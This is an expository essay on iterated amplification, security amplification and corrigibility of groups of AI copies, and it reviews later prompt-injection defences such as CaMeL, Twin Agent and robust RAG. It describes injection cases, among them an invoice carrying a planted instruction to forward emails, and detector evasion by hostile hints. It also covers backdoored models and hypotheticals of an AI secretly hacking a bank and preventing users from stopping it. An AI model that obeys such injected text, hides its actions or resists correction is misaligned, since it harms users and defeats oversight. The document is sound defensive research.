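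A system that can run any program can still be hard to attack. Web browsers routinely run programs from strangers and usually remain safe because they restrict what those programs can access. Such restrictions protect an overseer less, since the attacker wants a favourable verdict, and a program that controls the group's reply can supply one. It remains unclear how hard it is to make the copies follow an input as instructions when their job is to judge it.

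William Saunders, another participant in these discussions, added that developers may have to accept Turing completeness and hope that harmful inputs are hard to find or seldom work. But the less each copy sees, the harder it is for the group to notice that it is running somebody else's program, so the scheme may make the whole less secure even as it makes each copy more secure. Christiano gave Langlois the prize for showing why security amplification is likely to be harder than people might think.

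### Mistakes in dividing the question

A group can also go wrong because the question was badly divided, even if nobody has attacked the group and every copy has done its part properly. Suppose copy 1 in the earlier example always asks what the verb in a note tells the reader to do and whether people keep its object secret. This works for "Send passwords" but gives the same answer for "Never send passwords". Dai worried about such errors because dividing a task into subqueries is a lot like programming, and programmers make mistakes. The error will recur on every similar input, so a vote among groups that divide the question in the same way won't correct it. An attacker who discovers the error can exploit it as often as they like.

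Saunders suggested that a copy could try several approaches to the same question in parallel. That would help with "never" if most of the approaches checked for it. Dai replied that it would not help with a misconception everyone shared, for instance if the whole field of linguistics were wrong about some concept.

Such errors would also be hard to trace afterwards. A programmer with a faulty translation program can check whether each part's output makes sense. Dai did not see how copies could do this, because none of them can apply a fluent speaker's judgment to a whole sentence. Saunders proposed starting from the correct final answer and working backwards, asking at each stage how the replies to the subqueries would have to change. This could work when somebody supplies the correct answer, but Dai pointed out that several changes might fix the result, with no way to tell which was right.

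Christiano did not expect to use a mechanism like this. When something went wrong, he would add the case to a store of experience and trust the group to consult it and make better decisions. He wanted the group to make fewer errors in the first place than a system trained by reinforcement learning. Saunders questioned whether the group could consult such a store efficiently, because a large task involves a huge number of small decisions and each might depend on any past case.

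### Can corrigible copies form an incorrigible group?

Christiano's scheme needs the group to be corrigible, but Yudkowsky argues that corrigible members don't guarantee a corrigible group. He borrows the Chinese Room, a thought experiment by the philosopher John Searle in which a person who speaks only English answers questions in Chinese by following written rules. Searle used it to argue that the system doesn't understand Chinese, but Yudkowsky thinks the system can, even though the person doesn't. He adds that if the room orders a meal in Chinese, the person inside can't make it order a dish they like. Similarly, if none of the copies understands what the group is doing, their good intentions may have no influence over it.

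Yudkowsky asks how copies who can learn algebra in a day, but have only a day to work, could invent an advanced method for training neural networks. He doesn't see how they could, except by mechanically running a program that none of them understands. They could all be good people and still have no idea whether the program was using the method for good or evil. If the group instead searched for whatever its members approved of, he would expect a search much smarter than they are to find ways to manipulate them.

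Christiano agrees that a group of well-meaning copies can pursue the wrong goals, but he thinks this happens only when something in the system is optimizing for those goals. His plan is to start with weak copies that do no harmful optimizing, combine them in a way that adds none, and repeat. This is one answer to Yudkowsky's question about what further assumption would make the whole trustworthy, but the copies still need a way to recognise harmful optimizing. *Universality and security amplification* describes two ways it could appear.

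Copies pass ideas and habits to one another, and the ideas and habits that spread most successfully need not be the ones that help the user. This selection could eventually produce a pattern that behaves like an agent with goals of its own. Christiano thought that reliability and security amplification could probably prevent this if developers applied them to whole groups as well as individual copies. But he found the problem confusing and thought that the tools to analyse it were missing.

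Harmful optimization could also come from a series of sensible questions. Suppose a copy asks "What does the user want?" and receives a description of the user's values. It then asks "What behavior is best according to those values?" This second question treats the description as final. If the description is slightly wrong, the best way to satisfy it may include preventing the user from interfering. Christiano later recommended asking instead what to do given that the description is a best guess at this user's values. A copy that answers this question has a reason to check with the user. It should also reject any plan that requires taking away the user's ability to stop it.

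The copies therefore need to know which questions to avoid. Christiano thought it conceivable that a sufficiently paranoid person could already do this, but he mainly hoped that researchers would learn what makes optimizing incorrigible.

Dai doubted that the copies could retain such knowledge while working on small pieces. People's sense of how to be helpful, like a translator's knowledge of a language, may work only when they see a whole request in its context. Copies that saw only a fragment would interpret requests too literally and misjudge what the user would object to. Dai described an AI that is asked to make money and secretly hacks into a bank, not knowing that its user would consider this wrong.

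Christiano replied that this would be a failure of competence, and would be a failure of corrigibility only if the AI hid the break-in because it knew the user would otherwise correct it. He thought this kind of competence was easy enough to achieve, and that the mistake would not be serious enough to stop the system from improving under correction. His reply depends on the group understanding people well enough to use their corrections, and the copies may lose that understanding when they see only fragments. Dai's points about learning corrigibility in small pieces won $5,000, half of the prize money.

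## Why dividing a question could make attacks harder to find

Christiano's answer to each of the three kinds of weakness depends on the details of that weakness. In his follow-up, he tried to give a more general argument. If copies can break every question into simpler ones, and the simplest questions are harmless, then an attack on the group has to be more complex than an attack on one copy. To make this precise, he needed a way to measure how complex a question is.

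### Complexity as rarity

Christiano imagines that somebody asks him to pick a query at random. He considers every strategy he might use that isn't deliberately malicious, chooses one at random and follows it. One strategy might be to type random characters, and another to ask about something that happened to him. He writes µ(Q) for the probability that this process produces the query Q, and defines the query's complexity as

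k(Q) = −log µ(Q).

With base-2 logarithms, complexity is measured in bits, and a query of k bits appears about once in 2ᵏ draws. A query that appears once in a thousand draws has about 10 bits of complexity, and one that appears once in a million has about 20. Each extra bit doubles the number of draws needed to find a query, so Christiano's goal of doubling the difficulty of an attack in every round means adding one bit per round.

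A query is simple in this sense if people are likely to ask it, even if it is hard to answer. "What is the meaning of life?" is simple, whereas a string of twenty random letters has a complexity of roughly 94 bits or more.

The most important strategy, which the process uses half the time, is to draw a query from µ, consider how a group would answer it, and output one of the resulting subqueries at random. This defines µ partly in terms of itself, but the recursion ends because the other half of the time the process uses an ordinary strategy and stops. On average, it divides a query only once.

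The argument also needs two thresholds. The first, k⁰, is the complexity at which questions can no longer be divided, so a copy must answer them directly. The second, kᴬ, is the complexity of the simplest attack on one copy. The argument requires kᴬ > k⁰. Otherwise some attack would be too simple to divide, and a copy would have to read it whole, so dividing could not remove it.

This requirement may be hard to meet. Suppose the group relies on a billion different indivisible questions. The rarest of them has a probability of at most one in a billion, so k⁰ is at least 30 bits, and every attack has to be rarer still. By searching for attacks, developers could partly check whether this is true of a careful person.

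Suppose that every question with complexity above k⁰ breaks into strictly simpler subqueries. If a question put to the group leads some copy to read an attack, the question must be more complex than the attack, because complexity falls at each division. The attack's complexity is at least kᴬ, so the question's complexity is above kᴬ. The simplest attack on the group is therefore more complex than the simplest attack on one copy. Christiano hopes to repeat this, building groups out of groups, until no attack is simple enough for anyone to find.

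He also makes the stronger claim that the group will break any input of complexity kᴬ or more into pieces below kᴬ, which are safe. That doesn't follow, because if kᴬ is 40 bits, a 60-bit question might break into 50-bit pieces, and one of those could be an attack. The argument shows only that each round protects the group from the simplest attacks, so protection from the rest has to come from further rounds.

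The argument also assumes that the group goes wrong only if some copy reads an attack. Yudkowsky's Chinese Room and Langlois's program made of harmless steps both give reason to doubt this.

### When a subquery is simpler than its parent

The remaining step is to show that subqueries are simpler. Christiano's example is the subquery "when did [a] happen?", where the pointer [a] hides the name of an event. A group might ask this while working out whether [a] was a cause of the Great Depression, or whether [a] was a consequence of the Spanish flu. A subquery's parents are the questions that can lead to it, and each parent is another way for the random process to produce it.

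Call the subquery Q′ and its parents Q₁, Q₂ and so on, and suppose that every question has N subqueries. With probability ½ the process uses the subquery strategy. It then draws the parent Qᵢ with probability µ(Qᵢ), and picks Q′ from among that parent's subqueries with probability 1/N. Adding up over all the parents gives

µ(Q′) ≥ [µ(Q₁) + µ(Q₂) + …]/(2N).

The left side can be larger because other strategies may also produce Q′.

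The subquery Q′ is simpler than a particular parent Q if µ(Q′) is greater than µ(Q). The inequality guarantees this whenever µ(Q) is less than 1/(2N) of the sum of µ over all parents. Q's share of that sum is the chance that someone who saw only the subquery, and knew how common each parent was, would correctly guess that it came from Q. The condition is therefore that the parent must be hard to guess from the subquery. If N is 16, the chance of a correct guess has to be below 1 in 32, so the subquery must discard a little over 5 bits of information about its parent.

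Each bit discarded beyond that threshold makes the subquery simpler than its parent by another bit. With 64 equally likely parents, a subquery discards 6 bits and is at least 1 bit simpler than its parent, which is the doubling Christiano wanted. With a thousand parents, it is about 5 bits simpler. With ten, it discards only 3.3 bits, and the inequality doesn't guarantee that it is simpler at all. The threshold rises with the number of subqueries, so if a question produces a thousand of them, each must discard about 11 bits.

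Christiano thought the situation was better than the inequality suggests, for two reasons. First, some subqueries are so much simpler than their parent queries that people would ask them anyway, such as what a common word means. Second, the questions put to the group are also drawn from some distribution, and the more varied they are, the harder it is to tell which one a subquery came from. The second reason helps little against an attacker, who can send the same question every time.

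### Where the argument is weak

Strictly simpler may mean only very slightly simpler. If N is 16 and every parent's share is 1/33, just inside the limit, a division removes less than a twentieth of a bit. Finding an attack on the group then takes about 3% more draws than finding one on a single copy, and twenty such rounds would less than double the number of draws. An attack that appears only after several divisions is harder to find because the gains add up, but an attacker will look for one that appears after the first.

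An attacker can also look for questions that break the condition. Suppose a question concerns a long serial number, and one of its subqueries repeats the number. Almost no other question could have produced that subquery, so the parent's share is close to 1. The inequality then allows the subquery to be up to 5 bits more complex than its parent. A 40-bit question could therefore lead to a 45-bit attack, which would make the group 32 times easier to attack than a single copy. Two such divisions could make it about a thousand times easier. Pointers help because a copy that reads "when did [a] happen?" learns nothing about the event, but eventually some copy has to read what [a] refers to.

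A less obvious problem is that one attack on a copy can become many attacks on the group. For example, suppose an attack has a thousand equally likely parents and the random process produces it only as a subquery. With N at 16, each parent has about 3% of the attack's own probability, so each is 5 bits more complex, consistent with the argument. But together the thousand parents are 32 times as probable as the attack. Random questions will therefore trigger the attack 32 times as often when put to the group as when put to one copy.

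Christiano treats the complexity of the simplest attack as equivalent to the expected number of queries drawn before finding an attack. In this example, the complexity rises by a factor of 32, but the expected number of queries falls by the same factor. An attacker who can try many questions and see which ones work cares about the number of queries. That number rises only if copies seldom write the attack as a subquery, so much still depends on the copies' efforts to avoid writing anything dangerous.

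A more basic objection to the measure is that it includes only strategies that are not malicious, and a malicious person may quickly think of questions that would hardly ever occur to anyone else. Christiano allows for this by also measuring the complexity of a *source* of queries, defined as the largest value of log(η(Q)/µ(Q)), where η(Q) is the probability that the source produces query Q. A source with a complexity of c bits can make any query at most 2ᶜ times as likely as µ does. So if all attacks together have a probability of one in a trillion under µ, or about 40 bits, an attacker with a complexity of 20 bits succeeds at most about once in a million tries.

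This is also a useful way to think about training. A process that draws 100 candidates from µ and keeps the one the overseer likes best adds at most 6.6 bits, because it can't make any candidate more than 100 times as likely. But a language model's answers don't come from µ to begin with, and long training can select far more strongly than one choice among 100. The bound also gives no protection once an attacker has found an attack and sends it every time, because the attacker's complexity is then at least that of the attack.

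There is also no single µ, because it describes one person's strategies and half of it depends on how a particular group divides questions, which changes with every round. Comparing the simplest attack before and after ten rounds could therefore mean using two different measures of simplicity. Christiano wrote that there was "no way" this was the right definition, and he expected somebody to find a better one.

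He hinted that a better analysis would require the graph linking subqueries to questions to be a small-set expander. This graph has a dot for every question and a line from each subquery to each of its parents. In a small-set expander, any small group of dots has nearly as many different neighbours as possible. *Almost Optimal Lower Bounds under Almost ETH for Approximating Euclidean k-means* (2026) gives a version of the definition for graphs in which every dot has d lines. Any small enough set of w dots must have at least (1 − α)dw neighbours, where α is a small allowance for overlap. If d is 100 and α is 0.1, ten dots must have at least 900 neighbours between them, out of a possible 1,000.

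Christiano did not explain the hint, but it probably addresses the danger of a closed group of questions. For example, a few hundred questions about one invented phrase might have subqueries that come up only in answering other questions in the group. An attacker who starts inside the group stays inside it, and each subquery reveals a lot about its parent. Expansion rules out small groups of this kind. A subquery with at least 90 parents would easily meet the 1-in-32 condition if the parents were about equally common, but one very common parent could still make it fail.

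Nobody can draw the graph of all possible questions, and even with the graph, checking it for expansion might be too hard. According to the Small-Set Expansion Hypothesis, as stated in *Graph Partitioning with Demands* (2026), it is NP-hard to distinguish graphs in which some small set of a given size is almost closed from graphs in which every set of that size sends nearly all its lines outside. NP-hard problems are at least as hard as a large class of problems for which nobody knows a fast method. If the hypothesis is true, researchers would do better to design a way of dividing questions for which they can prove expansion than to check whether an existing one has it.

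### Correcting a program that is wrong on some inputs

Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld (1993), in *Self-testing/correcting with applications to numerical problems*, proved that input-specific failures can be corrected for certain functions. They considered programs that, like overseer B, give the right answer on most inputs and always fail on the rest. They showed how to use such a program to get the right answer on *every* input with high probability, without locating its faults.

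The simplest case is a linear function, meaning one for which f(x + y) = f(x) + f(y). An example is multiplication by 7 on the whole numbers from 0 to 999, where sums and products keep only their last three digits. Suppose a program P computes this correctly on all but ten of the thousand inputs, including 123. The right answer for 123 is 861, but P returns 0 every time.

We can correct P by drawing a random number r and computing P(x + r) − P(r) instead of P(x). If x is 123 and r is 500, the two calls are P(623), which is 361, and P(500), which is 500. The difference is −139, which wraps round to 861. This is the right answer for 123, although we never ran P on 123.

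Because r is uniformly random, x + r is too, whatever x is. Each call therefore has a 1% chance of using one of the ten bad inputs, and the chance that at least one of the two calls does so is at most 2%. This bound holds even though the calls are related, because the chance that either of two events happens is never more than the sum of their chances. If each of three voters uses a fresh r, the majority vote fails with probability at most 3(0.02)² − 2(0.02)³, or about 0.12%.

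| Method | Calls to P | Average failure rate | Failure rate on the worst input |
|---|---|---|---|
| P alone | 1 | 1% | 100% |
| Majority of three runs of P | 3 | 1% | 100% |
| P(x + r) − P(r) | 2 | at most 2% | at most 2% |
| Majority of three corrected runs | 6 | at most 0.12% | at most 0.12% |

The correction can double the average failure rate, but it spreads the failures evenly over all inputs, and voting can then remove them. Random wording in meta-execution is meant to work the same way, but the correction guarantees the result. The bound holds even if an adversary chooses both the ten bad inputs and the x to ask about, as long as the adversary fixes P before anyone draws r.

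The subqueries in this method are no simpler than the original question, since 623 is as hard to multiply as 123. The method protects P because the attacker no longer controls what P receives. For the same reason, two machines that don't communicate could each answer one of the calls without learning anything about x.

This property is called random self-reducibility. *Learning Randomized Reductions* (Erata, Paradise and colleagues, 2024) traces it to work by Goldwasser and Micali in the 1980s on encryption schemes. A function has this property if you can compute its value at any x from its values at other points, where each point, taken alone, is uniformly random regardless of x. The points may depend on one another, as x + r and r do.

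Polynomials also have this property when the arithmetic is done in a large enough finite number system. For a polynomial of degree d, the method picks a random line through x, runs P at d + 1 other points on the line, and uses the results to calculate the value at x. Each extra call is another chance to hit a bad input. If P fails on 1% of inputs, the method needs three calls for a polynomial of degree 2 and fails at most 3% of the time. At degree 49 the bound reaches 50%, and voting is no longer guaranteed to help.

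The method also corrects P only towards the function that P already computes on most inputs. Course notes from UC Riverside describe this as recovering the linear function that the program "encodes". If P multiplies nearly everything by 8 instead of 7, the corrected version will multiply everything by 8. Likewise, correcting an overseer with a misconception that affects most of its answers would make it more consistently wrong.

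### Why ordinary questions are different

Experts had previously derived such reductions by hand. To find out how many functions have them, Erata and colleagues built a program that evaluates a function at related random points and searches for an equation connecting the values. It found reductions for 43 of 80 mathematical functions, including the first one known for the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve used in neural networks. When a language model could suggest which points to try, the number rose to 64. The other 16 functions may still have reductions that the search missed.

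So the necessary structure is more common than anyone had noticed, at least in mathematics. But an equation is not enough for security. Erata and colleagues drew their test inputs from the range −10 to 10. If x is 9 and r is a random number from that range, x + r falls outside the range 45% of the time, and nobody has checked that the program works there. Numbers that wrap round avoid this problem, but most quantities don't wrap round.

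Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues met the same obstacle when they applied self-correction to machine-learning models in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024). They imagine a tax authority that buys a model for spotting fraudulent returns. The model is accurate on average, but its developer has hidden a backdoor that makes any return look honest when the address is altered in a particular small way. Earlier work had shown that such backdoors can be impossible to detect, so Goldwasser and colleagues tried to make them harmless without detecting them.

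Suppose the true answer is a linear function of n measurements. The method picks two random points on a straight line through the input. Each point, taken alone, is uniformly distributed over the permitted inputs. The method then fits a straight line to the model's predictions at the two points and reads off the value at the input. Repeating this and taking the median removes the effect of the occasional corrupted prediction. The number of calls to the model doesn't grow with n, but the effect of small prediction errors does, because the two points tend to be far from the input. For the answer to fall within a given tolerance, the model's ordinary predictions must be about 20n times as accurate, which is 2,000 times for 100 measurements. An improved version lowers this accuracy requirement when the noise in the true answers is harmless.

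They contrast their method with randomized smoothing, a common defence that queries a model at many points close to the original input and combines the answers. An attacker who controls the model can corrupt that whole neighbourhood without noticeably lowering average accuracy. This counts against some of Christiano's remedies. Asking many versions of a question with varied details, or rewording it at random, is much more like smoothing than like self-correction, because every version stays close to a question that the attacker chose.

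The guarantee also depends on the true answers having a known form. Goldwasser and colleagues prove results for true answers that are close to linear functions, polynomials, or certain yes-or-no rules, including those a shallow decision tree can express. They also show that every secure method of this kind needs assumptions about the data.

Querying a program can correct its errors only if the function it is meant to compute has some structure. Suppose two telephone directories are identical except for one person's number, and a program reproduces the first directory perfectly. For anyone who wants the second directory, the program is wrong on one entry. Querying it cannot correct that entry, because the program gives the same replies to someone who wants the first directory, for whom the entry is already right. The other entries contain no information about the disputed one. With multiplication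 by 7, every value is related to all the others, so a few wrong values stand out. The values of such a function form an error-correcting code, a message with enough redundancy to survive some damage. *Some Applications of Coding Theory in Computational Complexity* traces the explicit link between self-correction and these codes to Madhu Sudan's 1992 doctoral thesis.

For most questions an overseer has to judge, the answers constrain one another more than entries in the directory do, but less than the results of multiplying by 7. People can therefore often catch a mistake by approaching a problem from another direction. But there is no known way to add a random note to "Send passwords", ask about the sum, and subtract the random part from the answer, as one can with multiplication by 7. Meta-execution only splits the note into words, and the attacker still chose those words.

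## What dividing the work costs, and what tests of it show

Dividing a question into small pieces can make a skill unusable. Wei Dai gives the example of a translator who can't explain how they translate and has to read a whole sentence to do it.

### An overseer who knows less

Christiano accepted this loss. A group translating from French would get worse with each round of amplification, and after enough rounds it might know no French at all and could only recommend a dictionary. He called the result an "impoverished overseer", which can answer only the billion most common questions. A thousand words can form a billion three-word sequences, so a list of a billion questions would leave out most ordinary sentences.

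Whether this is acceptable depends on universality, that is, whether enough copies of such an overseer could together reach any level of ability. The group would lack the knowledge to solve some problems, including some that one person could solve alone. Christiano thought this might be tolerable if the group learned to consult outside sources, such as reference works and human experts, and kept what it learned in a memory for later copies. Outside sources can mislead the group too, but he hoped at least to separate that danger from the problem of training the overseer.

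If the impoverished overseer is universal, a giant table of a person's answers to simple questions would be enough to produce arbitrarily sophisticated reasoning, provided the group looked things up in it often enough. Christiano pointed out that if people are universal, such a table must exist, since it could include every question a person can put into words in a lifetime. Finding a small table is much harder, and he thought it would take a better understanding of intelligence. He gave about a 50% chance that amplification, if it worked well, would rest on a core of reasoning that researchers understood rather than a messy one learned from people.

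Dai asked Christiano to show how the copies would interpret a sentence about "some of the undisciplined children" in a class, who couldn't sit still for long. Dai had picked it because it is subtly ambiguous. Christiano's outline reached the obvious reading, that certain undisciplined children couldn't sit still. He conceded that the copies would have to go much deeper to find the other reading (that the undisciplined children tended to be like this) and might need to search a very large database for similar phrases, though an attentive reader can notice it without doing either.

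Dai had two objections to recovering the lost knowledge from outside. First, if the copies contribute little beyond carrying out literal-minded instructions, it is unclear why developers should use them rather than train an ordinary model directly on the outside knowledge. Second, the original danger returns when the group consults an expert. If the group shows the expert a whole problem, an attack in it may corrupt the expert, and the group will learn from the corrupted answers. If the group shows only fragments, the expert is in the same position as the translator.

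He also worried that a group that has to translate by applying linguistics may need a skill that is harder to learn than translation itself, and so fall behind systems trained the ordinary way. Machine learning could already learn translation from examples, but as far as he knew it could not learn enough linguistics to rebuild the ability from explicit rules. Christiano agreed that this restricts iterated amplification in general. Language models have since become good at discussing grammar, which weakens the example, but the same problem could arise with any skill that is harder to explain than to perform.

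### Experiments with people

Ought, a research organisation, studied how much people could achieve under these conditions. It called the subject factored cognition, in which a group does a complex mental task although each member sees very little of it. The experiments used human participants from around 2018 to 2020, before language models were good enough to replace them.

Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification* describes the possible designs. A worker has 15 minutes and can pass parts of the task to other workers. To calculate 351 × 5,019, for example, the first worker might ask others for 300 × 5,019 and 50 × 5,019 and then have somebody add up the results. Christiano's copies can return to an earlier state, but a person can't forget the last ten minutes, so a different worker has to take over each time and rely on written notes. Ought also noted that a mistake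 by the first worker ruins the whole answer, and that the chance of at least one failure grows with the number of workers.

By the end of 2018, Ought (2018) was building two web apps for such experiments. In Mosaic, people answered questions by asking further questions, while in Relay they could divide the work in other ways. One Relay participant later recalled a problem about prime numbers that plainly needed a fast test for whether a number is prime. Somebody could write the test in ten minutes without understanding the rest of the problem. This case is about as favourable as one could hope for, because the useful piece was obvious in advance.

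The clearest results came from an experiment on judging arguments (Ought, 2020). The researchers wrote short, structured arguments for claims about film reviews, some true and some false. Each participant saw one step of an argument, but not the review or the other steps. Participants who judged a claim with no supporting argument did no better than chance. They did better over a range of settings when the argument was divided into one or two levels of steps. With two levels, participants were also more likely to find a doubtful step in an argument for a false claim.

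So participants could catch some bad arguments that none of them had seen in full. But they judged the same material very differently, and the results depended heavily on how the researchers combined their judgments. Beating chance is also a modest result here, since anyone who had read the review could have checked the claim directly.

Owain Evans announced the results on a discussion forum and presented the work as a way to learn whether iterated amplification and related approaches were viable. A reader later asked what had happened to the work and what that implied for such approaches, but got no reply. Since no reason was given for ending the experiments, their end is little evidence for or against the idea. A few dozen people with no software to store and reuse their answers were unlikely to solve very hard problems this way.

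### Models that call themselves on parts of a text

Language models can now do the work of Ought's workers. Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025), in *Recursive Language Models*, built a system that stores the text as a variable in a programming environment, so no single model call has to hold all of it. In the first call, the model receives only the text's length, its opening and instructions for accessing the rest. It then writes code that cuts the text into pieces, sends pieces to further model calls and stores their answers. It can print parts of the text, but it sees only a shortened version of what it prints.

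The recursive system was designed to handle very long texts, and it does this very well. GPT-5 alone scored zero on questions that required searching a thousand documents, because the input, six to eleven million tokens in all, was too long for it. With the recursive system, it answered 91% of the questions correctly, at an average cost of $0.99 each. Zhang and colleagues estimate that having the smaller GPT-5 mini read everything once would have cost $1.50 to $2.75.

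Most of that gain came from keeping the text outside the model. A version that could write code but not call other models still scored 88%. Calling other models mattered more when the answer depended on nearly every line. The table gives scores for questions about large codebases and for a task that requires classifying every entry in a long list and combining the results. GPT-5 handed its pieces to GPT-5 mini. Qwen3-Coder, an open model, was weaker at this kind of work.

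| How the model handles the text | GPT-5, code | GPT-5, long list | Qwen3-Coder, code | Qwen3-Coder, long list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads it directly | 24 | 44 | 20 | 36 |
| Writes code, no further calls | 58 | 36 | 66 | 43.5 |
| One level of further calls | 62 | 56 | 56 | 48 |
| Two levels | 66 | 56.5 | 54 | 26 |
| Three levels | 58 | 58 | 44 | 32 |

On these two tasks, dividing the work into more levels left GPT-5's performance about the same or slightly better, but made Qwen3-Coder's worse. Zhang and colleagues traced the difference to errors in the code that Qwen3-Coder wrote. Each extra level gives it more chances to make such an error, and one failed call can spoil the answer of the call above it, as with the ten copies.

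A second test used problems made of many connected steps. Dividing them raised GPT-5.2's score from 37% to 93% in chess and from 54% to 87% in logic. But the score fell from 26% to 6% in mathematics and from 40% to 11% in computer science. When Zhang and colleagues added hints about how to divide the problems, the scores in those two subjects rose to 32% and 46%, slightly above the model's scores on the undivided problems.

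The model could therefore still do the mathematics, but it had divided the problems badly. This is more encouraging than Dai's example of a translator who can't explain their skill, because here somebody could supply the missing advice.

These results measure only ability. Zhang and colleagues did not test the system against attacks, and they list safeguards as needing more work. The design does not keep hostile text away from the first call, which receives the opening of the input and can print more of it.

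### Planning without reading

Security researchers have built systems with a stricter separation to try to stop prompt injection, in which an AI agent follows instructions in text it reads, such as an email or a web page, as if they came from its user. The best known of these systems is CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025.

CaMeL uses two models. The first reads the user's request and writes a program to carry it out. The second reads the untrusted text and extracts the values the program needs, but it can't change the program. The first model never receives these values and refers to them by name, much as a copy in meta-execution passes on a pointer without reading what it points to. According to *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025), the system also checks each tool call, taking into account where the data came from.

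Suppose the user asks the agent to pay an invoice. The plan is to find the invoice, read off the amount and account number, and make the payment. If the invoice also contains an instruction to forward the user's emails, the agent won't forward them, because the plan has no such step and the model that wrote the plan never reads the invoice. A false account number is harder to stop, because the agent could follow the plan exactly and still pay the wrong person. CaMeL deals with this through rules about which data each tool may accept, so its protection also depends on someone writing the right rule for every tool.

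In *Twin Agent*, Hu, Jacob and colleagues (2026) measured how much this protection reduces task completion on AgentDojo, a set of office, travel and banking tasks for agents. CaMeL stopped every attack but completed only half as many tasks as an undefended agent using the same model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. To save computation, they let CaMeL retry a plan only three times instead of ten. CaMeL's developers reported that it completed about 35% of tasks with all ten retries.

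| Test | System | Tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | Undefended agent | 61.9% | 41.5% |
| AgentDojo | CaMeL | 30.9% | 0% |
| AgentDojo | Twin Agent | 62.9% | 0.1% |
| Software repair | Undefended agent | 61.2% | 97.0% |
| Software repair | Two agents, no messages between them | 0% | 0% |
| Software repair | Twin Agent | 62.5% | 0% |

Stricter rules reduce the number of completed tasks even when the planning itself works. *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) describes a system that writes the entire plan before using any tool. It then labels every piece of data by how secret and how trustworthy it is, and rejects any plan in which untrustworthy data would determine a sensitive action. With these checks on, no attack on AgentDojo succeeded, but the share of tasks completed fell from 53% to 29%.

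Most of the loss came from legitimate requests. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to find a friend's payment details on the friend's website and send $50. The website is untrusted and the payment is sensitive, so a strict rule blocks the request. The paper's agent lets the planning model approve certain data flows in advance. This recovers some usefulness, but the model must judge which flows are safe without seeing the data.

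Planning without reading the data can also work across several requests. Girrens and Wang store each result under a short trusted description, so a later plan can use "the Acme invoice" without the planner reading the invoice. With the checks on, later plans found and used an available earlier result about 90% of the time. *SecureClaw* (2026) similarly gives the planning component reference numbers instead of protected text, and lets only a separate component act on the outside world.

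Some work can't be planned in advance. An agent that repairs software has to read a bug report to learn what is broken, and anyone can write one. When Hu and colleagues withheld the report from the repair agent and allowed no messages about it, the agent repaired nothing. Twin Agent relaxes the separation slightly. One agent reads the untrusted text but can't act. It sends short hints to a second agent, which can act but never reads the text. With hints of at most 100 characters, the second agent repaired as many bugs as an undefended one, at about twice the cost.

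Hu and colleagues assume that a successful attack on a strong model takes more text than a useful hint does. This closely resembles Christiano's requirement that the simplest attack be more complex than the simplest useful questions, although he measured rarity rather than length. As expected, Hu and colleagues found that longer hints made the agent more useful but also easier to attack.

They then tested Twin Agent against attacks designed with its defences in mind. A separate detector screens the hints, but hostile hints got past it at least once in 57 of 232 tasks, and in 11 of those the second agent eventually did something harmful. They reran each of the 11 tasks five times, and none of the 55 runs ended in harm. If an attack on a task worked half the time, all five reruns would be harmless only about 3% of the time.

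The short hints therefore seem to have turned attacks that would nearly always work into ones that occasionally work, and voting can reduce occasional failures. If each run had the same 4.7% chance of harm (11 in 232) and runs failed independently, a majority of three runs would fail about 0.6% of the time. Hu and colleagues suggest combining several runs this way but did not test it. They also don't guarantee that a better attack wouldn't succeed more often, whereas CaMeL's separation rules out some attacks whatever the text contains.

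### Giving each voter a different document

Some defences guarantee the right answer by changing what each voter reads. Many AI systems answer questions by retrieving documents, for example from the web, and reading them together. One malicious document among ten can change the answer. Taking a vote between ten identical copies of the model doesn't help, because all ten read the same malicious document.

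Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, have the model answer from each document separately and then take a vote over the answers. Suppose an attacker controls one document out of ten, and six of the other nine lead to one answer and three to another. The attacker's single vote can't close a gap of three, whatever the document contains. In general, the attacker can't change the result if the leading answer among the other documents is ahead by more votes than the attacker controls.

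This guarantee does not need the copies to fail independently. Even if every copy shares the same weakness and the bad document always misleads any copy that reads it, only one copy reads it, so it corrupts one vote instead of all of them.

On multiple-choice questions with ten documents and no attack, a Llama 2 model answered 78% correctly this way, compared with 79% when it read everything together. If an attacker controlled one document, the right answer was still guaranteed on 69% of questions. This guarantee is much stronger than evidence that the method withstood a particular set of attacks, because it also covers attacks nobody has thought of. It weakens as the attacker controls more documents. In a test with short written answers, it disappeared once the attacker controlled five of the ten.

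Written answers are harder to count, as Christiano found with plans. Xiang and colleagues tried two methods, one of which collects the keywords that appear in several answers and has the model write a final answer from those alone. For short answers, they could guarantee an accuracy of between 26% and 38%, depending on the model, the method and the questions. For short biographies, the keyword method lowered a Mistral model's score from 78 to 65 out of 100 even without an attack, because the keywords leave out much of what the documents contain.

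*ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) loses much less. It also begins with a separate answer from each document, but uses the answers only to decide which documents to trust. A second model checks every pair of answers for contradictions. The system then finds the largest group of documents whose answers don't contradict one another, preferring higher-ranked documents if there is a tie. The main model reads that group together. The table shows biography scores for GPT-4o mini with ten documents. In the last two columns, one of the ten is malicious.

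| Method | No attack | Bad document ranked first | Bad document ranked last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read all documents together | 81.0 | 65.6 | 9.8 |
| Combine keywords from separate answers | 61.2 | 60.4 | 61.4 |
| Use separate answers to choose documents | 80.1 | 77.9 | 79.0 |

Shen and colleagues prove that, if the attacker controls at most a fifth of the documents, the chance of trusting a bad one shrinks exponentially as the number of documents grows. But the proof assumes a very accurate contradiction checker. If eight of ten documents are honest, the checker must wrongly report a contradiction between two honest answers less than one time in 16. The checker they used is right about 91% of the time on a standard test and 70% on a deliberately difficult one. Those scores don't measure quite the same error, but they make me less confident in the proof than in the experiments.

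The proof also assumes that a bad document leads to an answer that conflicts with the honest ones. This is reasonable when the attacker wants to change the answer, but it doesn't cover a document that agrees with the others on the question and does harm in some other way. Such a document would still reach the main model.

Voters who each see one document can't answer a question that depends on combining two. Xiang and colleagues tested only questions that a single document could answer, and suggest dividing harder ones into parts and voting on each part. Another option is to give each voter several documents. In its standard test, *PRA-RAG* (2026) draws random sets of three from eight retrieved texts, one of which is malicious. The malicious text appears in 37.5% of sets, so most are clean. With two malicious texts, 64% of sets would contain at least one. Larger sets give each voter more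 information to combine, but they also expose more voters to each malicious text.

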